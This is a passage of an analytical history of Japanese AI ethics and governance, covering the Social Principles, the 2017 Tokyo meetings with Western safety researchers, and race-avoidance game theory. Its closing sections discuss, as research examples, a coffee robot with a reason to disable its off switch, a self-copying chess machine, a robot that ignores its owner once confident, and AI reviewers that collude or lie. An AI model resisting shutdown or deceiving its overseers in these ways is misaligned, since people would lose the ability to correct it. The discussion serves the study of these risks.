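The board studied AI because of Society 5.0, the Japanese government's name for a future society that would follow the hunting, farming, industrial and information societies. The cabinet had adopted the idea in January 2016 as part of a five-year science plan. In briefing slides for the board, the Cabinet Office defined Society 5.0 as a society that closely combines cyberspace with the physical world, meets people's varied needs regardless of region, age, sex or language, and gives them comfortable, active lives. The office described AI as the key to achieving this.

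One of the board's examples is a shared bus service in a sparsely populated village. It collects passengers' destinations and works out a new route for each trip, so nobody has to wait for a timetabled bus. This combination of digital data and a physical service lets an elderly villager who can no longer drive get to the doctor. The board also noted that the villager may need a smartphone to book a seat.

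Wright regards Society 5.0 as largely a rebranding of the "information society" that Japanese planners had promised since the late 1960s. Those planners also predicted less drudgery, more creativity and a harmonious society. In 1988 the historian Tessa Morris-Suzuki argued that automation was more likely to bring insecure work and surveillance. Her argument is a good reason to distrust the grander claims for Society 5.0, though on-demand buses would still be an improvement.

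### The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI

In May 2018 a new Cabinet Office council began writing principles for this society. The minutes of its first meeting, the Cabinet Office's *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), list Osamu Sudoh, who also led the communications ministry's work, as chair. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony's computer science laboratory was vice-chair. Members came from universities and companies such as Toyota and Hitachi, and others represented doctors and older users of technology.

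The Government of Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, adopted in March 2019, begins with three philosophies. Under dignity, people should use AI as a tool and not become too dependent on it or let others use it to control them. Diversity and inclusion means that people of all backgrounds can pursue their own well-being. Sustainability covers both the environment and social inequality. Seven principles follow:

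1. **Human-centric:** AI must not infringe constitutional or international human rights, and people must decide for themselves how to use it.
2. **Education and literacy:** Everyone should be able to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science.
3. **Privacy:** People should have a real say in how others use their personal data.
4. **Security:** Society should weigh AI's benefits against its risks and pay for research to reduce the risks.
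5. **Fair competition:** No country or company should use a dominant position to collect data unfairly.
6. **Fairness, accountability and transparency:** AI should not discriminate unjustly, and people should get suitable explanations of when and how others use it.
7. **Innovation:** Researchers should cooperate across borders, and the government should remove rules that get in their way.

The council addressed the Social Principles to society as a whole, and especially to lawmakers and officials. It asked developers and businesses to write and follow more specific principles of their own and wanted countries to agree on such principles in a "nonregulatory, non-binding framework".

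The council also called for an "AI-ready society", one that has changed enough to benefit fully from AI. It said five things had to change: people's abilities, social systems, industry, the conditions for innovation, and governance. For hospitals to use AI to read scans, for example, doctors would have to understand its biases and health insurance would have to cover its use. New companies would need a fair chance to sell such systems, hospitals would need to share records in a common format, and somebody would have to deal with mistakes.

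Wright objects that this makes society adapt to technology when technology should adapt to society. The phrase "a society adapted to the use of AI" supports him, but the council also wrote that humans must set the objectives and keep asking what they are using AI for. Wright goes further and calls the principles utopian, quoting a line about transcending borders, race and gender. In context, that line is only about who should work together on research.

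### What the principles leave out

The Social Principles do not mention AGI, superintelligence, loss of control or military AI. The dangers to "the survival of humankind" mentioned in the introduction are environmental problems, inequality and the depletion of resources, which AI is supposed to help solve.

Wright describes the Social Principles as essentially a consolidation of the communications ministry's drafts, but they omit the drafts' principle of controllability. The nearest substitute is the requirement that people decide how to use AI, which assumes that the AI will do what they decide.

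The security principle states that current AI can fail in rare situations or under deliberate attack, and warns against depending on one kind of AI or a few kinds. Suppose ten regional power grids each use a different AI, and each AI has a 1% chance in any year of a fault that causes a blackout. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten grids fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. If all ten use the same AI and share its faults, the chance is 1%. Diversity would therefore make some disasters far less likely, though it would not help much if several different systems all pursued goals their owners did not intend.

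The council was silent about AGI even though some of its members knew the subject. Hori had put human extinction first in his list of anxieties about AI. Kanai had helped to organise the 2017 meetings with foreign safety researchers, and Hiroshi Nakagawa published an article on multiple AGIs in the month the council first met. Matsuo and Ema were also members. The Cabinet Office's *令和4年度 第2回 人間中心のAI社会原則会議 議事要旨* (2022) lists Yamakawa as a member representing WBAI in December 2022, more than three years after the council had finished the text. A likelier explanation than ignorance is that the council was writing for lawmakers, companies and foreign governments, and wanted principles that all of them could accept.

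### The dropped principle against military AI

The same wish for agreement kept the most distinctively Japanese proposal out of the principles. A council member told Wright in 2021 that the council had debated a principle that would have explicitly prohibited the military development or use of AI, including autonomous weapons. The proposal was similar in spirit to Article 9 of Japan's constitution (unrelated to Article 9 of JSAI's code), which renounces war and the use of force to settle international disputes.

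Most of the others hesitated. The interviewee understood why, calling it "really scary to write that kind of thing in an official Japanese document". Prime Minister Shinzo Abe was trying to amend Article 9 at the time, so even a non-binding principle based on it might have looked like opposition to the government. The council also wanted an international consensus, with a text that both the United States and China could accept, so it dropped the proposal. The interviewee concluded that the published principles contained no specifically Japanese values.

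This is one person's recollection, about two years after the event, but it fits what had happened on the Advisory Board. Ema had asked at the start how to handle dual use (civilian technology that also has military uses). At the last meeting, Harayama admitted that the board had not managed to include it. Ema suggested at least mentioning that people might use AI in ways its designers never intended.

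Japan could have kept the ban as a national principle and left it out of its international proposals, much as it has a pacifist constitution without requiring other countries to adopt one. The need for consensus therefore only partly explains why the council dropped the ban. The council treated a domestic document as a draft of international principles, and so gave up the one principle that would have committed Japan to something other governments had not already accepted.

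### Did Japan shape the OECD and G20 principles?

The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and in June the G20 endorsed principles modelled on them. All three experts Wright interviewed thought Japan's documents had helped set the international agenda and had influenced the OECD in particular. In its 2019 guidelines, the communications ministry similarly claimed that Japan had led the discussions and that an international consensus had followed. But the interviewees had worked on the Japanese principles and the ministry was describing its own success, so neither source is independent.

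Documents from the time show that Japan pressed the subject early and repeatedly. The communications ministry raised it at the G7 in April 2016 and held a forum with the OECD that November. Two months later, a ministry official told the Advisory Board that the response had been mostly favourable and that the OECD intended to take the work further. The OECD and the ministry held a two-day conference on AI in Paris in October 2017, according to Tsuchiya's slides. Japan also hosted the G20 in 2019, which gave it considerable control over the agenda.

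The documents are much weaker evidence that Japan influenced the wording of the OECD's principles. A timeline in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (Iino 2024), a set of slides by an economy ministry official, puts the Social Principles only two months before the OECD's. That was probably too late to change much, so the communications ministry's drafts of 2016 and 2017 are more likely sources of any influence.

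Similar wording wouldn't prove much either, because the Japanese drafters had borrowed from others. One interviewee said that the ministry's advisers had combined existing principles from sources including the IEEE and the Future of Life Institute. The council's minutes show that its members compared their wording closely with the European Commission's. If the Japanese and OECD principles both include transparency, both may have taken it from a third document. Showing that Japan changed the text would require an OECD draft that changed after a Japanese proposal. The evidence supports the smaller claim that Japan helped put AI principles on the OECD's agenda and then used its G20 presidency to spread them.

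### Ethics-washing or sensible soft law?

Wright accuses the Japanese government of ethics-washing on a national scale, meaning that it adopted ethical principles to look responsible while putting off regulation or real change. The principles define few of their terms and have no means of enforcement. Wright thinks officials cared less about the content of the principles than about being seen to lead, especially by people at home. He argues, as he does about the JSAI code, that talk of the future distracted from present discrimination. Ema had calculated that women made up only 13.8% of the people who created the Social Principles, which would be four out of 29, although the principles call for an inclusive society.

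The figure is embarrassing, and Wright correctly notes that the government offered no way to check whether anyone followed the principles. His claim that it treated ethical risks as a matter for the future is less convincing. The Advisory Board deliberately studied products close to the market, such as credit scoring, and the Social Principles prohibit unjustified discrimination by race, gender and age. Someone worried about superintelligence could instead complain that officials paid too little attention to the future.

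The charge also implies bad faith, which is hard to prove from three interviews and a set of policy documents. Officials were open about the principles being voluntary. Ichikawa (2025) notes that the Cabinet Office had little AI expertise and relied on staff on short transfers, mostly from the communications and economy ministries. An office like that might write principles and fail to follow them up without intending to deceive anyone.

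Japanese officials also had a serious case for soft law. In 2019 the economy ministry argued that fixed rules would not suit fast-changing technology and that the state should regulate by setting goals. For example, instead of requiring every car to have a driver holding the wheel, the state could require cars to injure fewer people per million kilometres than human drivers do, and let manufacturers decide how. Officials thought that different industries needed different rules, and at the Council of Europe they argued for binding rules only in sectors that needed them, to avoid stifling innovation.

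This is a reasonable way to regulate cars, because a regulator can count injuries and order a recall. But someone has to measure the result and act when a company misses the goal, and the Social Principles provide for neither. Goals are also harder to use for a disaster that has never happened, because there is nothing to count. The officials' argument is therefore stronger for the kind of cases in the Advisory Board's table than for the subject of its column.

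### The AI law and what followed

The government has mostly kept to soft law. In April 2024 the communications and economy ministries issued joint guidelines for businesses, and in May 2025 parliament passed a law to promote AI, which sets no fines for developers. A Cabinet Office outline of the bill lists Japan's research capacity and industrial competitiveness first among its principles, and also includes transparency and international cooperation. The bill provides for a national AI plan and a strategy headquarters. The AI Strategic Council's *Interim Report (Tentative)* (2024) explains the thinking behind the law, and *Japan Shifting AI Strategy* (Habuka 2025) calls the approach a "light touch". When the government asked for comments on a draft of the plan in June 2026, the Japan Association of New Economy, which supports a light touch, objected that less than a week was far too short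 and asked for about a month. Views of AI have changed more than the approach to regulation. The Social Principles described AI as a tool, but in April 2026 the ruling party's *AI White Paper 2.0* described it as shifting from a mere tool to "an actor that carries out tasks".

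## The October 2017 meetings in Tokyo between the two communities

Matsuo had told the Cabinet Office's advisers about Asilomar in January 2017. That October, several people from the English-language safety network came to Tokyo for three meetings over four days: a large public symposium, a workshop on cooperation, and a small discussion about avoiding a race to build powerful AI.

### The AI and Society Symposium

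The Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Research Center at the University of Tokyo hosted the symposium on 10 and 11 October. Kanai told the communications ministry that 560 people came over the two days, for five keynotes, fifteen talks and five panels. Safety was only one of the event's purposes. According to the University of Tokyo's *AI and Society (2017/10/10-11)*, the centre hoped to help the Japanese AI community develop contacts abroad and to bring industry and research closer together. Kanai also hoped Japan would develop a network of universities, start-ups and public bodies like Montreal's.

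CSER's *AI & Society Symposium* (2017) names the main visitors from the safety network, including CSER co-founders Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn and its executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Stephen Cave came from CSER's sister organisation, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). Francesca Rossi of IBM and Viktoriya Krakovna of DeepMind worked on safety inside companies.

The keynotes were mostly about what AI could do. According to Synced's *Tokyo* (2017), Hiroaki Kitano of Sony proposed building an AI that makes discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, as a harder alternative to the Turing test. He was later vice-chair of the council whose Social Principles do not mention AGI. Marek Rosa, head of the Czech company GoodAI, presented a plan for building general AI from a hierarchy of skills. Hod Lipson of Columbia University said he would not be surprised to see sentient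 machines within a few decades.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought fears of an "evil AI" were far from reality. He argued that a harmful AI would need to be both intelligent and autonomous. A computer virus acts on its own but isn't intelligent enough to hurt people on a large scale, while AlphaGo is intelligent but can only play Go. He said his six-year-old son was more autonomous than any AI system. This was a fair description of AI in 2017, but it gives little reassurance about later systems. Rosa explained on the same programme how he meant to build such a system.

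Krakovna, Rossi and Hiroshi Nakagawa of the University of Tokyo spoke in a session on the long term. Krakovna surveyed technical safety research and Rossi discussed value alignment. Nakagawa argued that AI would inevitably cause unemployment and that people would have to use AI to solve the problem. The panel concluded that long-term work does not distract from near-term problems, since both matter. The speakers thought that high-level insights from research on current systems were more likely than details to carry over to more advanced ones.

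### Krakovna's impressions

After a week in Japan, Krakovna wrote in *Tokyo AI & Society Symposium* (2017) that Japanese researchers seemed more open than Western ones to discussing controversial topics such as human-level AI and consciousness. Most people were more interested in near-term ethics but also curious about long-term problems.

These are one visitor's impressions from a first conference in Asia, and the programme probably shaped them. Kanai's company was trying to build artificial consciousness, and the organisers had reserved part of the symposium for consciousness and "strong AI". Researchers who found these subjects embarrassing had less reason to attend. The Cabinet Office's advisory board discussed superintelligence in only one column of its report, and a visitor there would have formed a different impression.

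Krakovna also described a panel on the next breakthrough in AI, with Kanai, Rosa and Yasuo Kuniyoshi of the University of Tokyo. They wanted more research on intrinsic motivation (a machine's drive to explore without an outside reward), on learning through a body and on gradual learning. They also encouraged researchers not to avoid philosophical questions, such as how to define consciousness. Krakovna thought this attitude was especially helpful for long-term safety research and wanted more of it in the field.

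The Western talks were more repetitive. Speakers repeatedly pointed out that AlphaGo was not AGI and used the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Krakovna suggested that they find less overused examples.

### A workshop about cooperation

Araya, CFI, CSER and the university's AI centre held the second meeting, Beneficial AI Tokyo, on 12 October. According to the University of Tokyo's *Beneficial AI Tokyo*, the organisers observed that most groups working on safe and beneficial AI were Western, mainly from English-speaking countries, and wanted voices from elsewhere. However, only three of the ten organising committee members worked in Japan: Ema, Kanai and Ayako Fukui, also of Araya.

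Kanai gave the attendance as 90, the number the organisers had planned for, while CSER gave it as around 100, probably by rounding up. CSER added that more than half of the attendees came from "Japan and nearby countries", so the number of Japanese participants is unclear.

In the morning, Ema moderated a panel of non-profit and academic groups. Krakovna spoke for the Future of Life Institute, Ó hÉigeartaigh for the Cambridge centres, and Hideaki Takeda for JSAI. John Havens represented the IEEE's ethics initiative, and Bing Song came from the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank. Tallinn then moderated a panel with speakers from GoodAI, Google, Microsoft Japan and the online retailer Rakuten. Matsuo represented the Japan Deep Learning Association, and Rossi represented the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies had founded to develop good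 practice.

Four of the nine members of JSAI's ethics committee appeared on the day's panels, including Toyoaki Nishida, who joined Ema and Tallinn for the closing discussion. Yamakawa and Takahashi, the Japanese researchers who had thought most about superintelligence, were not among the listed speakers, so the visitors heard mostly from people who worked on professional ethics and policy.

The afternoon programme covered 13 topics in two hours of breakout sessions. One was technical AI safety, and another was whether choices made soon could have long-term consequences. Three were about building communities or working across borders, and the rest ranged from bias and regulation to whether AI would benefit the world's poorest people. Participants could get to know each other in two hours, but they could hardly make progress on a technical problem.

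The organisers also promised that nobody would reveal who had said what. This let participants say things their employers might have objected to, but makes it hard to know whether the Japanese and foreign participants disagreed about anything.

### The Tokyo Statement

The participants endorsed a joint statement of about 200 words called "Cooperation for Beneficial AI", which others could sign online. The University of Tokyo's *The Tokyo Statement* contains the text. The statement argues that AI will soon affect everyone, no matter where people develop it, so everyone shares the task of making it beneficial. It calls for "cooperation, not competition", both within and between societies, and for all cultures and nations to have a voice. It also calls for AI to contribute to sustainable human flourishing, be "demonstrably safe, reliable and robust", and fit the values of the communities that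 will use it.

Much of this resembles the Asilomar principles, which also call for cooperation, safety, alignment and shared benefits. CSER described the workshop as continuing the spirit of Puerto Rico and Asilomar, and the advisory council included Tallinn and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Taken literally, the Tokyo wording is stricter on safety, because the Asilomar principles call for verifiable safety only where it is applicable and feasible, and nobody in 2017 knew how to demonstrate that a very capable AI was safe.

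The Tokyo Statement does not mention the Asilomar principles' most distinctive subjects: superintelligence, existential risk, self-improving AI, human control and autonomous weapons. Almost anyone could endorse it, and a company could do so without changing its plans.

The most interesting difference is that the Asilomar principles refer to "human values", whereas the Tokyo Statement refers to the values of "the communities in which it will be deployed". The Tokyo wording is a sensible way to handle some disagreements. For example, when a hospital AI has to report that a patient is dying, people in one country may expect the doctor to tell the family first, while people in another may expect the patient to hear first. The developer can set up the AI differently in each country.

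But the patient may disagree with the community. If most families want to keep the diagnosis secret and this patient wants to know, the statement does not settle whose values the AI should follow. The statement also assumes that an AI mainly affects the place where people use it, which is hard to reconcile with its opening claim that the effects will be global. A trading program run by a bank in Tokyo could suit Japanese values and still ruin farmers in Brazil. For a superintelligence, the relevant community would be all of humanity, so the phrase would offer no more guidance than "human values".

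A "voice" for every nation is similarly vague, since it could mean anything from a veto to a seat at a conference. The participants did not set up an organisation to hear these voices or set a date for another meeting.

### The workshop on avoiding a race

On 13 October, 14 people met at Araya's office for a workshop that GoodAI organised with the AI Roadmap Institute. According to the report by Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, five of them worked in Japan: Yamakawa, Ema, Kanai, Fukui and Nicholas Guttenberg of Araya. The others included Tallinn, Cave, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Shahar Avin of CSER, as well as Danit Gal of Peking University, who had questioned JSAI's committee about Article 9 that May. None of the listed participants worked for a government ministry or a leading AI laboratory. The workshop was the most direct meeting on record between Yamakawa and the Cambridge researchers that week,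 and its subject was much closer to his concerns than most of what was discussed the day before.

The report warns of two dangers from a race to build "transformative" AI, meaning a general AI or a narrower one powerful enough to have similar effects. Developers might neglect safety to finish first, and the winners might keep the benefits for themselves. Neither danger requires bad motives, because even developers who want to help humanity may hurry.

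In a simple example with invented numbers, two laboratories compete for a prize worth 100, and each can test its system properly or skip the tests. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one skips the tests, it always wins. But an untested system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both laboratories with nothing. The table gives a laboratory's average payoff, first if the winner keeps everything and then if the loser gets 40% of the prize.

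| The laboratory's choice | Winner keeps all: rival tests | Winner keeps all: rival skips tests | Loser gets 40%: rival tests | Loser gets 40%: rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 50 | 0 | 50 | 32 |
| Skip tests | 80 | 40 | 48 | 40 |

If the winner keeps everything, each laboratory does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and end up with 40 each instead of 50, along with a one in five chance of disaster. If the loser gets a share, a laboratory does better by testing as long as it expects its rival to test too. But if it expects its rival to cheat, it still does better by skipping the tests.

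This is roughly why Rosa and colleagues wanted to make it "okay to come second" and to build trust. They thought that developers who were open about their values and goals and acted consistently would more easily form lasting alliances. They also suggested that developers write rules on the assumption that somebody else will build transformative AI first, or that they will have no part in building it. This idea was based on the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". Other proposals were to study past races, find incentives to cooperate, and compare regulation with self-regulation. Avin was building a version of the computer game *Civilization V* that included superintelligence, so that players could explore the problem.

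All of this is sensible, but the promises would be hard to enforce, because a laboratory that has just built the most powerful technology in history may no longer need its allies. The workshop's list of open questions includes how to make a winner keep its agreements and what to do about people who refuse to cooperate.

The participants did not agree that a race was necessarily bad. Competition can produce better solutions, and some thought people should guide the race instead of trying to avoid it. They also discussed two ways the race might develop. A single developer could get years ahead, much as Britain's technological lead helped it build an empire, or several could advance together, like the United States and the Soviet Union in the early space race. A general AI made of many specialised parts might help preserve a balance of power, because different people could control different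 parts. Takahashi analysed similar outcomes the following year, with much more attention to physical limits.

The report's working assumption was that the world was then in a race for narrow AI, and that a widely recognised race for self-improving AGI might begin in about 15 years. Within only about half that time, companies were openly competing to build AGI, though it remains unclear whether the winner will take everything.

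The three GoodAI authors also wrote that "at the moment people present a greater risk than AI itself", and that media fearmongering could only damage constructive discussion. This was their own view, and whether people or AI were the bigger danger is still on the list of questions for later. They were probably right about 2017, since no AI could have taken over anything then. But the contrast is a misleading guide to the future, because the danger of a race comes largely from the unsafe AI that people might build in it.

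GoodAI also had a stake in the matter. Rosa (2017), in *Report from the AI Race Avoidance Workshop, Tokyo*, described it as a company trying to build human-level AI with $10 million of his own money, and the workshop report included concerns about "overregulation". But a company that cared only about winning would have had little reason to hold the workshop. GoodAI planned to open a public contest for solutions on 18 January 2018.

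### What happened afterwards

The first results were publications. On 31 October the Future of Life Institute posted a Japanese translation of its open letter on AI research, nearly three years after the Puerto Rico meeting. The translation, *AI Open Letter Japanese* (2017), uses a term for "open letter" that normally means a public demand for answers. JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 33 No.2 (Mar. 2018)* (2018) lists a special issue on the symposium, with an introduction by Ema and Hirotaka Osawa. The special issue's seven articles include one on long-term safety and one by Ema on international networking.

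Kanai reported that Price wanted to continue exchanges with Japanese institutions, and that discussions had begun about connecting researchers in Japan to CFI's international network. Havens hoped that more people from Japan and the rest of Asia would help write the IEEE's standards, and planned to hold a meeting in Japan.

The workshop gave its name to a continuing activity, Beneficial AI Japan, which the University of Tokyo dated from 12 October 2017. In May 2018 Beneficial AI Japan helped to organise another international workshop, on a different subject. According to the Policy Alternatives Research Institute's *Appropriate distance between humans and machines*, the speakers came from France, Russia and Japan, and discussed emotional machines, care for the elderly and changes to the human body. None came from the British or American safety groups. Osawa described research on programs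 that deceive each other in the party game Werewolf, and said that such work should take account of social norms. Safety researchers also had good reason to care about machines that deceive, but at this workshop the topic came up as a question about people's relationships with machines.

The University of Tokyo's AI centre joined the Partnership on AI, and the order of the university's news list suggests that it did so after that workshop. Membership gave the centre a lasting formal link to an international organisation, but that organisation worked on good practice across the whole field of AI, and membership did not necessarily involve joint research.

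Some personal connections lasted longer. Gal later moved to CFI in Cambridge and wrote about Japan's role in AI governance for *AI Principles to Practice* (Ema, Gal and colleagues, 2021). This collaboration involved people who had attended all three main encounters of 2017 (JSAI's panel in May, Beneficial AI Tokyo and the race workshop), but it was about policy and came more than three years later.

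The known follow-up to the October meetings consists of publications, a change of membership, a workshop on other subjects and a few continuing relationships. It is unclear whether the meetings led to joint technical papers, research grants, student exchanges or long visits by 2020, or whether the organisers ever held a second Beneficial AI Tokyo.

Interest in alignment also grew outside the universities. *Welcome to Rationality and Friendly AI in Tokyo (仮)* announced plans for regular meetups, starting in autumn 2018, to bring together local and foreign people interested in rationality, cognitive science and alignment. The announcement has no obvious connection to the October meetings. Tokyo later hosted conferences on AI safety in 2024 and 2025. *Interested in AI Safety?* invited researchers from Japan and abroad to the second, a free afternoon workshop.

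## How the Japanese and English-language framings differed

The people who met in Tokyo could all endorse a short statement, partly because it left out the subjects on which their work differed most. The table compares the Japanese cases with English-language safety research on five questions.

| Case | Main source of danger | What they studied | Remedy | Standing of AI | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
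| JSAI code | Careless researchers and human misuse | The researcher, and any AI that joins society | A professional code and public debate | Possible member of society | Now for people, later for AI |
| WBAI | AI unlike humans, or in one company's hands | One AI made of many modules | Brain-like design and open development | A mind people can talk to | AGI by about 2030 |
| Takahashi | One AI pulling ahead of the rest | Many competing AIs | None proposed | Independent agent | No dates |
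| Yamakawa's 2019 model | Conflict among humans and among AIs | A society of agents | Agents that arbitrate and watch each other | Peacekeeper | No dates |
| Communications ministry | Accidents and loss of control in networks | Connected systems | Non-binding principles | Something humans should control | Up to the 2040s |
| Cabinet Office | Harmful or unfair products | Society as a whole | Education and soft law | Tool | Products close to the market |
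| English-language safety research | A capable system with the wrong goal | Usually one AI and the people overseeing it | Research on goals and oversight | A system people must be able to correct | Before superintelligence, whenever that is |

The framings in the Japanese rows differ from each other almost as much as they differ from the one in the last row. Takahashi took his subject from Bostrom, and the ministries wanted to keep AI under human control, which is closer to the Berkeley researchers' view than to Article 9 of the JSAI code.

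### Human conflict or the wrong goal

Yamakawa worried most about a world in which many people and machines each had the power to destroy everyone. The standard English-language example was Omohundro's chess machine, which causes trouble even when people are not in conflict with each other.

Solving either AI alignment or conflict between AI owners would leave the other problem unsolved. If ten rival countries each owned an AI that did exactly what its government wanted, alignment would have succeeded, but the countries could then fight a far more destructive war. If a single world government with no enemies built a very capable AI and gave it a badly specified goal, the AI might kill everyone even though humanity was at peace.

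Researchers in each community often assumed away the problem that the other was studying. Yamakawa's 2019 work assumes that agents are honest and have been given the right goal, so it does not address alignment. Much English-language alignment research considered one machine serving one person, leaving out the question of whom the machine should serve when people disagree.

In the Japanese framing, the danger was conflict, so the remedies were to bring people together, share the technology and write rules that everyone could accept. The English-language framing focused on the danger of a machine with the wrong goal, which meant somebody had to work out how to give it the right one. The Japanese remedies were easier to act on, since a ministry could publish principles in 2017, when nobody had a method for making a superintelligence safe. But most of them relied on the goodwill of either developers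 or the machines.

But the two framings overlapped. The Asilomar principles warn against racing, Bostrom wrote about worlds with several superintelligences, and Cambridge researchers went to Tokyo to discuss how laboratories could avoid a race. In Japan, the communications ministry's advisers cited research on AI that games its stated goal, and JSAI's ethics committee found such research convincing. Yamakawa later became a director of the AI Alignment Network while still chairing WBAI, according to Yamakawa's online profile.

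Some of the difference also comes from comparing different kinds of document, such as a code of conduct with a mathematical research agenda. JSAI wrote for a profession, and the ministries wrote for governments and companies. Their documents have much in common with their closest foreign counterparts, the IEEE's report and the OECD's principles. The gap is also much narrower among people who wrote about superintelligence, such as Yamakawa and Bostrom. The clearest remaining difference is that few people in Japan were doing technical research on alignment.

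### Partner or tool, now or later

Danit Gal, who had questioned JSAI's committee about Article 9, compared South Korea, China and Japan on a spectrum from "tool to partner", according to Heath's (2020) summary of *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*. In the chapter itself, Gal (2019) concluded that Japan's official principles were moving towards treating AI as a tool, while Japanese society was actively seeking and creating AI and robots that resembled partners.

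The official half of this account fits the record well. In early 2017 JSAI imagined AI as a "quasi-member of society", and by 2019 the Cabinet Office was telling people to use it as a tool. Matsuo sat on both committees, but the two bodies had different jobs, so the change doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

Views on timing also depended more on people's jobs than on their nationality. Officials studied products that companies might soon sell. Yamakawa, who wanted to build AGI, expected superintelligence to follow it far sooner than Kurzweil expected. English-language researchers disagreed about timing too, and Weld and Etzioni doubted that superhuman machines were an immediate danger.

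Some Japanese writers thought the serious harm had already begun. The philosopher Minao Kukita (2019), in *The Impact of Human-Evaluating AI on Interpersonal Relationships and Its Ethical Implications*, wrote about systems that score people. Amazon had scrapped a recruitment system that marked women down, and American courts used a program that predicted reoffending no more accurately than ordinary people guessing. Kukita's less familiar worry was that people who are trusted often try to deserve it, but a company that rejects everyone with a bad score never gives them the chance. Satoshi Kurihara, in *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生*, listed bias, lost jobs and autonomous weapons among the threats people feared from AI, and looked for ways for humans and AI to live together.

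### Two proposals in one paper

In October 2020, researchers from Japan and abroad held an online symposium on AI and brain science. Five of them (the neuroscientist Kenji Doya, Ema, Kitano, the brain scientist Masamichi Sakagami, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley) turned the discussion into a paper, *Social impact and governance of AI and neurotechnologies* (2022). It makes two proposals for keeping AI safe, one about the goals of a single machine and the other about relations among many machines.

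The first is Russell's "assistance game". It starts from a criticism of how engineers normally build AI, which is to give a machine a fixed objective and let it find the best way to achieve it. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, just as Omohundro's chess machine has a reason to copy itself. Russell would replace the fixed objective with three principles:

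1. The robot's only aim is to satisfy human preferences.
2. The robot does not know what those preferences are, and knows that it doesn't.
3. It learns about them from the choices people make.

The uncertainty gives the robot a reason to let people stop it. Let U be the value of its plan to its owner. If the robot goes ahead, the expected value is E[U]. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it asks first, and the owner allows the plan only when it is good, the expected value is E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than E[U] or 0.

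For example, suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being harmful and worth −20. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the owner will stop the plan if it is harmful. The robot therefore asks, and lets the owner switch it off.

The result is weaker if owners make mistakes. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer one time in five. Asking is still best at first, with a value of 3.2. But if the robot becomes 95% sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 8.5 and asking only 7.4, so it does better by ignoring its owner. That is fine if its confidence is justified, but if it has learned the wrong lesson about what people want, it will ignore its owner when people need the off switch.

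Doya and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot starts out certain that people's real preferences are impossible, no evidence will correct it, and it will behave much like the coffee robot. They therefore recommend giving it a very broad range of initial beliefs. They also admit that people's choices are poor evidence of what they want, and that an AI might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Social media algorithms already do something similar when they make users more predictable.

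The paper would give no weight to a sadist's pleasure in another person's suffering. Most people would agree, but somebody has to decide which preferences to exclude, and a machine can't make that decision just by learning what everyone wants.

The other proposal is to copy how human societies limit power. Democracies have elections and term limits, economies have antitrust laws, and scientists review each other's work. Doya and colleagues suggest using many open-source AI programs with different designs and overlapping abilities. These programs would explain their answers and review each other in committees. For instance, an AI that runs a power grid might need several others to accept its reasons before it could cut off a district. The community would eventually exclude an agent that behaved selfishly.

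This could catch a fault in one design, but it has problems of its own:

- **Shared mistakes:** Programs with different designs may have learned the same error from the same data.
- **Communication:** Identical agents could exchange their internal data directly, but agents with different designs could not. The diversity that makes review useful also makes it harder.
- **Unequal ability:** A reviewer may not notice a flaw in a plan by a much more intelligent agent, or a lie in its explanation.
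- **Collusion:** The reviewers might agree with each other against the interests of humans.
- **Misuse:** The authors think the most immediate danger from autonomous agents is that extremists will exploit them, and open-source agents are easier to exploit.

They also want humans to take part in all non-routine decisions, but leave open how to guarantee this as the number of AIs grows.

The two proposals are compatible, as the authors point out. Assistance games address what goals each AI should have, and peer review might limit the damage when an AI has other goals. The proposals don't divide neatly into Western and Japanese, since the authors cite a paper co-written by the American AGI researcher Ben Goertzel for peer review among AIs. The authors also cite Russell when they describe lethal autonomous weapons as the most imminent and serious of AI's many risks, so the best-known advocate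 of research on goals was also worried about misuse.

### Nishigaki's argument from autonomy

Toru Nishigaki, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo, rejected the idea that machines would surpass people at all. Yamamoto's book review of *AI Genron* sets out the argument of Nishigaki's 2018 book, and Nishigaki, in *The Future of Kokoro in the AI Era*, gives a short version in English. It goes roughly like this:

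1. Living things make their own rules of behaviour and change them in ways that nobody outside can fully predict.
2. Machines follow rules that come from outside, so an observer could in principle predict what they will do.
3. Only something that makes its own rules can have free will or be responsible for its actions.
4. An AI therefore cannot be responsible for what it does, even if it is complicated enough to look autonomous.

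Nishigaki used the same distinction to argue that AI would not exceed human intelligence, even if many systems were linked through the internet. He also saw a contradiction in hoping to reach perfect knowledge by copying the brain, which is imperfect. But a superintelligence would only have to be much better than people, not perfect.

The line between living things and machines is also less clear than Nishigaki suggests. Doya and colleagues describe experiments with small robots called Cyber Rodents, which recharged from battery packs and exchanged parts of their programs by infrared. Over generations, the robots evolved reward functions that the experimenters had not written, so that the sight of a battery or another robot became rewarding. Nishigaki could reply that the experimenters wrote the rules of that evolution, but humans didn't choose the rules of their own evolution either.

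An AI doesn't need this kind of autonomy to be dangerous. The chess machine that copies itself to another computer is following its programmers' rule exactly. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program, learned without any human games and became stronger than any human player, but Nishigaki would still call it a machine. Kawashima (2016), in *Foundations of the ethical issues regarding artificial intelligence*, similarly argued that the AI of the third boom must serve purposes set by humans. Alignment researchers could accept this, because they worry that humans will set those purposes badly.

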